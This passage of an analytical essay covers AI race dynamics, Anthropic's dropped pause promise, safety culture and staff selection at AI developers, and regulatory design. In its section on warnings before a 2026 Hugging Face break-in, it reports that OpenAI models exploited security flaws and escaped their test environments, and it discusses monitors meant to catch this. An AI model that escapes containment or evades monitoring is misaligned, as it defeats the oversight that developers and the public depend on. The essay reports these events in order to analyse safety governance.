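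In this model, one company's restraint helps because the other two slow down as well. But the model treats all three companies as equally careful, so the ones left at the frontier are no less careful after one leaves. We therefore can't use it to judge whether the most careful developer should be the one to stop.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Real people may not calculate as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them in a game where each ran a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. The table shows how many points a player earned in each round.

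| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two shared them if they tied. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to their Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

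Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player could win by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds. That choice carried a risk of about 7% when the maximum risk was 60%, and 10% when the maximum was 90%.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The results about rivals come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, and exploratory analyses are more likely to turn up patterns by chance.

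In that analysis, players tended to copy their opponents. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

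Copying can encourage restraint, since players were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how companies respond to a danger they share. The participants also had far less at stake than a company does.

### Every developer can call itself the careful one

Even if its rivals would keep going, a developer has a reason to stay in the race only if it is more careful than they are. Most developers can claim to be. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety. Musk started xAI in 2023 after years of warning about AI. Each new company increased the competitive pressure on the others.

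The founders may all have been sincere. Suppose that in the earlier example A and B both have a true risk of 20%, but each believes its own is 10%. Each calculates a risk of 18% if it continues and 20% if it stops, so both continue. The true risk of continuing is 23%. The same reasoning leads every developer to continue, including those that misjudge their own risk.

Outsiders can't easily correct such mistakes, since they rarely check whether developers follow their own frameworks. Developers also know little about each other. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to compare itself with its rivals. A company in that position cannot be sure that its rivals are less careful, but its argument for continuing depends on their being so.

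Some differences between developers are real. By the end of 2025, several companies that had promised a safety framework had not published one, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove many of its safeguards. These facts support a claim that Anthropic is more careful than the least careful developers, but they are much weaker evidence that it is more careful than its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

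### What a careful developer adds by staying

A careful developer at the frontier can study the strongest models, show that safeguards are affordable and advise governments with some authority. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that laws in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks. But Anthropic is judging its own influence, and governments were also pressing companies to act at the time. The framework that others imitated also still contained the promise to pause, so the policy that replaced it may not set the same example.

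A careful developer that stays in the race also adds danger, because one more competitor makes the others hurry. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two companies race and 75% when three do, even though Gan assumes that the number of companies doesn't affect the danger at a given speed. A third company would have to be much more careful than the other two to offset that increase. A leader that continues also keeps producing models for other companies to copy.

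Critics of Anthropic's change also argue that a lone pause could alert governments. Officials may discount companies' warnings about AI because the companies often keep building it, but a company that gave up billions of dollars in revenue would be harder to ignore.

Officials would learn more from a pause if developers rarely paused when the danger was mild. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is severe. If a developer would pause 50% of the time when the danger is severe and 5% of the time when it is mild, a pause should raise the government's estimate to 71%. But if the developer has promised to pause at an ambiguous threshold, it might pause 30% of the time when the danger is mild, and a pause should then raise the estimate only to 29%. Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that its old thresholds were ambiguous in this way.

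Defenders of the change add that a company that paused alone might look deluded, while its rivals might find it easier to raise money and hire. A company in the lead may also be more persuasive when it asks everyone to slow down, because it is not asking for time to catch up. But its appeal is less convincing if it has already said it will carry on regardless.

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, made the best-known general case against pausing in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose argued that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real models, so a pause would leave them studying weak ones. Meanwhile, computing power would keep growing, and capabilities could jump when the pause ended. Belrose also argued that research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

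Belrose was writing about a pause imposed by governments, and the objections apply differently to a single company. If one developer stops, the others keep training models, so the industry is less likely to make a sudden jump later. Work would still move to less careful companies, as Anthropic fears. The paused company's researchers could keep studying its existing models but might have little access to stronger ones built elsewhere.

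Belrose's point about research also challenges the models of AI races. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can escape the danger by slowing or stopping in time, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge advances at the same pace whether or not anyone builds stronger models. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been, even if capabilities stand still. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down in Gan's model would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies.

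Much of the disagreement about pausing is therefore over how much safety researchers can learn from existing models. This may depend on the kind of safety work. A company can improve its security against theft without a stronger model, but it is harder to find out how a more capable system would deceive its testers before such a system exists.

### Loosening the rules one step at a time

Anthropic's argument also depends on the company staying as careful without the promise as it was with it. But Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, so a looser promise could make it less careful.

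The company responds that a difficult but achievable goal works better than an impossible one. It now publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. It has also promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against weapons misuse. Strict thresholds can also distort risk assessments, because staff who know that one test result would halt the company's main business have a strong reason to interpret it favourably. A company that can report a high risk without having to stop may report it more honestly.

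Critics reply that a company which can rewrite a promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep never really made one. Some people may have joined or supported Anthropic because of the promise. The argument for dropping it can also be used against any promise the developer still holds to, because some rival will promise less and the developer can say that keeping its word would only help that rival.

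A developer can give up most of its extra safeguards in this way and still be stricter than its competitors. Suppose its safeguards score 80 out of 100 and those of its least careful rival score 50. Each year it closes half the gap to stay competitive, so its score falls to 65, then to 57.5 and then to about 54. Every year it can truthfully say that it is more careful than that rival. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's would not prevent this. Its other condition, that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, might do more, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

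A developer that drops a promise to pause hasn't necessarily become less careful, because the pause might have hurt the developer without protecting anyone. Whether Anthropic has become less careful depends on whether it delays releases when a delay would be useful but expensive. A record of such delays would be good evidence that it is still careful, but the wording of its policy can't settle the question.

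### The pauses Anthropic still promises

Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, such as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
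| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is sensible, because a leader's pause matters most. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the most advanced model, so a company that is behind cannot reduce it by stopping. Anthropic would also give up less by pausing when its lead is large.

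Neither promise to delay covers what may be the most likely case, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one has weak or unknown protections. Anthropic would then have to explain its decision in public, but it could carry on. It could also carry on if it didn't know where its rivals stood, because both promises require it to wait only when it has firm evidence. If its rivals adopted the same policy, closely matched developers could all keep going because they lacked evidence about one another, even if each would have stopped had it known that the others were careful.

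## Safety culture inside the developers that remain

A company's promise to delay a dangerous model has no effect unless someone there is willing to invoke it, perhaps against colleagues who have worked for months towards a launch date. Whether anyone does depends on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and incentives that determine how it treats risk when safety conflicts with speed or profit.

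The nuclear industry began using the term "safety culture" after advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their report on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion. The report left the term's meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is almost the same.

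The definition covers individual attitudes as well as management because the advisers thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It also requires attention in proportion to the danger, so a company that halts work over every trivial fault doesn't have a better safety culture than one that halts only for serious ones.

### Signs that an outsider could check

The advisers expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so they listed practical signs of a good safety culture. Many of these signs also apply to an AI developer.

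| Question | Sign in a nuclear plant | Evidence in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delay a release? | A separate safety unit reports to senior management, and company policy puts safety above schedules | The safety team has postponed a launch, and its head still has the job |
| Does bad news travel upward? | Junior staff can take a concern straight to the plant manager | Records show which warnings reached executives and what they did next |
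| What happens to dissenters? | Managers reward staff who raise concerns and avoid punishments that encourage people to hide errors | People who objected to a release win promotion as often as their colleagues |
| What gives way when a deadline and a test conflict? | Staff follow procedures even when a quicker method exists, and bonuses don't depend on output alone | The company moves the launch date instead of shortening the test |

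Most of this evidence concerns what a company did when safety required sacrifices. Counts of reported problems can mislead. Suppose one developer has 50 near misses in a year and its staff report 40, while another has 100 and its staff report five. Judged by reports alone, the second developer would look eight times safer.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A plant that closes for repairs loses income, but it can usually sell its electricity again when it reopens. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers for good, so the same caution can lose it more money. Plant operators also have written limits for temperature and pressure, whereas AI developers often disagree about what a test result means.

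### Staff can leave more easily than companies

A frontier developer often has poor alternatives to staying in the market, so if its rivals ignore a safety rule, it will probably stay and adapt. It has spent heavily on models that soon become outdated, and it may have signed long contracts for computing power. It may also have no other business, though it could rent out its chips, which are valuable when computing power is scarce.

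A good researcher can leave more easily than a company can, because several companies may offer similar work at similar pay. A researcher who earns 100 and could earn 95 elsewhere will leave once working for a careless employer feels worse than losing 5. The same carelessness might not come close to making the company itself leave the field. Uneven enforcement can therefore change who works at the leading developers without changing which developers remain.

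In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes mainly from the people in it. People apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), the organisation hires those who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Over time the staff become more alike. Schneider thought this could be dangerous, since people who think alike may not notice that the organisation needs to change.

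An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a workforce can change. A developer with 100 researchers, 40 of them careful, starts cutting corners. Each year, 25% of the careful researchers leave, compared with 10% of the others. The developer fills every vacancy, but its reputation puts off careful applicants, so only 20% of the new staff are careful. The number of careful researchers falls from 40 to 33 after one year, 28 after two and 24 after three. If these rates hold, the number eventually settles at about nine.

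Suppose that five researchers, picked at random, review each release, and that any careful one would object to a dangerous model. The chance that someone objects falls from 92% at the start to 75% after three years and 38% in the long run, even though the company keeps the same review procedure and nobody changes their mind about safety.

Promotions can favor speed over safety, because managers can point to an on-time launch but usually can't prove that they prevented an accident. The IAEA's advisers therefore suggested asking whether a nuclear plant could name cases in which someone's attitude to safety had decided a promotion. An AI company that can't name any is probably promoting people mainly for speed.

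Newcomers also learn what is normal from their colleagues. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how NASA engineers and managers gradually came to treat damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets as an acceptable risk, because shuttles kept returning safely. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. A new AI researcher whose first three launches all involve shortened tests may likewise think shortened tests are standard. Hiring more careful people would then help less, because some of them would learn the same habit.

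### Do dishonest people choose different jobs?

Schneider's model implies that people with different scruples choose different employers. Economists have tested this with games in which players can lie for money without anyone knowing for certain whether they lied.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked university students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher totals. Honest totals would average 147, and only about one honest student in 100 would report more than 173, but roughly a third of the students did. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also gave the game to government nurses, and those who appeared to cheat were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, so the game seems to be related to behavior outside the laboratory.

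*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Denmark. Students who were more honest in a dice game were more likely to want to work in the public sector. The dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. The researchers concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants.

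One explanation for the difference is that Indian government jobs offered more opportunities to break rules without punishment. If so, weak enforcement attracts the people who would gain most from it. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and both studies measured the jobs students wanted, which may not be the jobs they got.

In *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2023) followed business and economics students into work. They first measured the students' trustworthiness in an experiment. Those who had taken jobs in finance several years later had been less trustworthy in the experiment than those who had not.

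These results make it plausible that different AI developers attract different kinds of people, but we can't tell from them which developer attracts whom. High pay at frontier developers might draw people who care mostly about money, as in Denmark, although it also helps a careful company keep its staff. Honesty in a dice game is also different from caution, since a person might inflate a score to win a few dollars and still refuse to release a model that could help someone build a weapon.

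### Can a workplace make people less honest?

A workplace may also change the people who join it, so job choice can't explain everything. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) tried to isolate this effect in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly split them into two groups. One group answered questions about their jobs, and the other answered questions about matters such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. Each winning toss could earn $20.

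The employees who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%. Since the groups were random, the difference suggests that thinking about banking made some people less honest. People in other industries showed no such effect. But the gap between the two groups of bankers was only about two thirds of a toss per person, and all the bankers worked for the same bank.

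In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks which agree to such a study may have better cultures than those that refuse. That objection is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to test, since a bank with something to hide can decline to take part. The original result may be true of the one bank they studied, but it is weak evidence about banking in general and even weaker evidence about AI companies.

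### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

AI companies have not allowed experiments of this kind, so most of what outsiders know about their cultures comes from staff who left or complained.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

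Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team a month earlier, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. That August he told *Fortune* that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. It looks as if careful staff were leaving, although the estimate comes from a critic who had already left himself.

Not everyone who left OpenAI did so in protest. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on safety research, but wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He left Anthropic about six months later and is now chief scientist at another developer, Thinking Machines. Taken alone, his move to Anthropic might look like a judgment on OpenAI's safety culture, but he denied that it was.

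Public statements are also an incomplete record of why people leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of those who refused. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI dropped it. Some people who left earlier may have kept quiet to protect their shares, though others may have had no complaint.

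### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives months before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told the newspaper that the company added no new security measures.

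In this case the bad news did reach management, but meeting the deadline took priority. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also failed to act on several later signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. The IAEA's advisers wanted managers to slow down under these conditions.

Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A large company receives many warnings, and we don't know how many of the others executives acted on or how many proved groundless. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and deals promptly with reported problems.

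OpenAI has also changed its conduct since the break-in. In late October it said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. It had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Pausing a company's best models is expensive, so it is better evidence of caution than a new policy document. But it is weaker evidence than a pause before the accident would have been, because OpenAI was already facing investigations and a great deal of bad publicity when it paused.

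### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

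OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

Other reports give some possible reasons for the firings. OpenAI reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives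 met, so the company had reason to worry about leaks.

The three gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they don't believe they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Their individual explanations differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation.
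- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she says, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She reports telling the executive within minutes after opening a sensitive message by accident.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

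Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without OpenAI's evidence. Both could be partly true, since someone can do valuable safety work and still break a confidentiality rule. Such rules can also protect the public, because a leaked design may help a less careful developer catch up.

The effect on the remaining staff depends only partly on who was right. If employees can't tell what the three did wrong, they may avoid even the contacts with outside experts that OpenAI allows. Korbak and colleagues say former coworkers are already afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. This would take little effort and would help even if the dismissals were justified. Comparing the number of concerns staff raised before and after October could show whether they have become more reluctant to speak up, but only OpenAI has those figures.

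### What 1,171 employees asked for

Many people who worry about the pace of AI development have stayed in the industry. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394, about a third of the total.

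The signatories say that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The earlier models of AI races predict something close to this. Developers can employ people who would welcome a common rule and still keep racing if there isn't one.

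However, signing the letter was not a hard test of anyone's caution. Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down now and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Employees of those companies who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. Holding up an employer's launch is much riskier, and the letter doesn't show how many of the 1,171 signers would do it.

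### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic has long attracted people unhappy with safety at other developers, such as Leike, who went there after leaving OpenAI. But its reputation is now in dispute. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", accusing it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning others about the danger, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

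*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the signatories range from Nobel and Turing prize winners to Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to halt the race altogether, also signed. Verdon and Soares are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, so their shared complaint is probably more about its branding than its safeguards.

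Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, so "quietly" describes that change poorly, although the signatories may have other changes in mind. Some of them also work for or lead other AI companies. Neither point makes the criticism wrong. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of some prominent people, but it contains no information about how the company treats an employee who wants to delay a release.

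The statement could still affect who works at Anthropic. If careful researchers believe it, fewer of them will apply. Some may go to a developer they consider no better, and others may leave the industry. The share sale may also affect who stays. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension around the sale involving effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and people hoping to profit from it. Once employees can sell their shares, both those who dislike the company's direction and those who came only for the money can better afford to leave, so the average employee could become more or less cautious.

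### If careful staff gather in one company

The best-known figures on moves between developers favour Anthropic. In its 2025 *State of Talent Report*, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff two years after hiring them, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

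We would expect that pattern if careful people were gathering at Anthropic, much as advisers with misconduct records gather at certain financial firms, but also if Anthropic were simply growing fast and its shares were rising in value. The figures cover engineers in general, so we can learn little from them about safety staff, and they predate both the weaker promise and the November statement.

Independent safety ratings also put Anthropic at or near the top, but the differences among the leaders are small. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five companies scored D or lower. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement against Anthropic, which is consistent with the index because a C+ is a poor grade, even as the highest one given.

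Such ratings rely heavily on what companies publish, which can differ from how they behave. The July 2025 edition credited OpenAI as the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Fifteen months later, three former OpenAI safety employees warned that staff were afraid to speak.

The industry may not become safer even if careful people are moving to one company. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers, and 60 of the 200 are careful. As before, five randomly chosen researchers review each release, and the careful ones object to any dangerous model.

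| Careful researchers | Chance that at least one reviewer objects | Chance that at least three object |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in each company | 83% in each | 16% in each |
| 50 in one, 10 in the other | 97% and 41% | 50% and 1% |

If one objection is enough to stop a release, gathering the careful researchers in one company lowers the average chance of stopping a dangerous model from 83% to 69%. If stopping a release takes a majority of reviewers, gathering them raises the average from 16% to 25%, because careful people then have influence in at least one company.

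But if both companies have a dangerous model and either one could cause a catastrophe, both reviews must succeed. The chance that both do falls from 69% to 40% when one objection is enough, and from 3% to 0.4% when a majority must object. A careful researcher may therefore do more good by staying at the careless company, provided its managers listen to objections and the researcher doesn't gradually accept its habits.

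## Rules that keep careful developers in the market

Careful staff have more influence when their employer can obey a safety rule and stay in the market. Legislators can design rules with that in mind, but every design lets some developers avoid complying.

| Design | Gap it closes | Who can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Breaches that nobody notices | Exempt and foreign developers |
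| Larger fines | Penalties too small to matter | Developers that nobody catches |
| Reports from chip and cloud suppliers | Large training runs that nobody knows about | Developers that make their own chips or need few |
| Market access only for those who comply | Developers based abroad | Developers with few customers in that market |
| A voluntary code with penalties | Developers that no law covers | Developers that never sign |
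| Duties on model developers and on the companies that build on their models | Rules that cover only part of the supply chain | Foreign model developers |
| A pause that starts once rivals join | The cost of being careful alone | Developers outside the agreement |

### When fines hit honest firms

In the earlier model, a firm with no scruples obeys a rule when pF exceeds its compliance cost k, so better detection and larger fines both deter cheating. The choice between them matters more if the regulator sometimes punishes innocent firms, much as clean athletes sometimes fail drug tests.

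Suppose a firm that complies is fined by mistake with probability q. It earns P − k − qF, while an unscrupulous firm that cheats earns P − pF, so complying is more profitable only when (p − q)F is greater than k. If compliance costs k = 30, cheats are fined with probability p = 0.1, and q = 0.02, the fine F must exceed 375. An honest firm then expects to lose more than 7.5 to mistaken fines. If P = 100, its payoff falls from 70 to less than 62.5, and an honest firm that could earn 65 elsewhere leaves the market.

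| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of punishing an honest firm | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Honest firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 375 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2% | 79 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 20% | 150 | 30 |

The honest firm's loss equals k divided by (p/q − 1), so for a given k it shrinks as p/q rises, where p/q is how many times more often the regulator punishes cheats than honest firms. Better inspectors therefore help both the regulator and the honest firm. If the regulator catches more cheats only by suspecting everyone, the honest firm loses more.

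Regulators are likely to make mistakes when enforcing AI rules because so many of the terms are vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on a proposed US framework, argues that whether anyone can enforce the rules depends on how their terms are defined. A careful developer may run a greater risk of a mistaken fine, because a detailed safety framework contains more promises that a regulator could wrongly conclude were broken.

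Closer inspection also takes staff. The proposed framework would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry out evaluations. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI could finish 12 evaluations on time, eight of the 20 models would be released without a completed evaluation. A developer that wanted to hide a problem with its model could also release it when CAISI was busiest.

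Permanent inspectors might notice more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks.

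Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the model's terms, embedded evaluators raise p, but pF stays close to zero if F does. Bad publicity is a kind of penalty, and evaluators could supply evidence for a lawsuit, but evaluators who need the company's permission to stay have a reason to be lenient.

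### Chips and cloud computing

Because employers report wages separately, tax offices catch most of the wages that workers don't declare. The nearest equivalent in AI would be reports from the companies that sell or rent out computing power.

A large training run is hard to hide from cloud companies. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A developer could split the work among ten cloud companies so that each saw only 3,200 chips, but a regulator that collected reports from all ten could add them up. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required cloud companies to report certain large training runs by foreign customers.

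Such reports would show who was training a powerful model but not whether the developer had tested it, so they would be more useful for finding hidden developers than for catching known ones that neglect safety. A stronger rule would forbid suppliers from serving any developer that had not met its safety duties. That could work on a foreign company that would ignore a fine, as long as it still depended on those suppliers.

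Requiring chip and cloud suppliers to report large users would miss some developers. Google designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, so it would be reporting on itself. A Chinese developer may be able to buy chips made in China or smuggled there. A developer that copies a stronger model through distillation may stay below any threshold based on computing power.

Export controls use the same suppliers for a different purpose. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ways to hold back Chinese developers. These controls can stop a foreign rival from overtaking a more careful developer, but they don't make the rival more careful. In Gan's model, a contestant's odds depend on its head start, so a control that delayed the rival by two months would cancel the disadvantage of a two-month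 safety delay.

### Selling only to those who comply

A government can also require developers to follow its rules if they want to sell in its market, wherever they are based. In the earlier example, a firm moved abroad because it could earn 98 there and only 85 by complying, but this assumed it kept all its customers. Its gross profit was 115, so it would stay if lost sales from moving cut that profit by more than about 11%. A government with a large market can therefore get a developer to comply even when moving is otherwise cheap.

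The heads of three leading developers have proposed versions of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares each with an existing regulator:

- Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, paid for by the industry and overseen by the government. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of selling in the market.
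- Sam Altman proposes an American-led forum modelled on the IAEA. It would certify companies and countries, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

Many brokers who left FINRA's supervision kept selling retirement products under an insurance licence. An AI standards body would face the same problem if it covered models sold directly to customers but not the same models built into another company's software.

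Restricting market access also works poorly against harms that don't depend on sales. Europe could ban a model and still suffer a cyberattack carried out with it from elsewhere. A developer that gives its model away has no European revenue to lose. A threat to ban the best model on the market may not be credible either, because the ban would also deprive the government's own businesses of it.

### What happened to the chemical industry's code

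A developer that the law does not reach might still agree to a code of conduct. The American chemical industry tried this on a large scale after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required its members to follow it. In the code's early years, the association had no explicit penalties for members that fell short, and outsiders did not verify what members did.

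In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used public records of toxic emissions to compare members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

This is also adverse selection, except that the worse companies are joining a code rather than the better ones leaving a market. A company with a bad record has more to gain from looking respectable than one that people already trust, and membership takes little effort if nobody checks compliance. Members' slower progress is harder to interpret, because companies did not join at random and the dirtier ones may have had problems that took longer to fix. Still, these results give little sign that the code was making its members cleaner.

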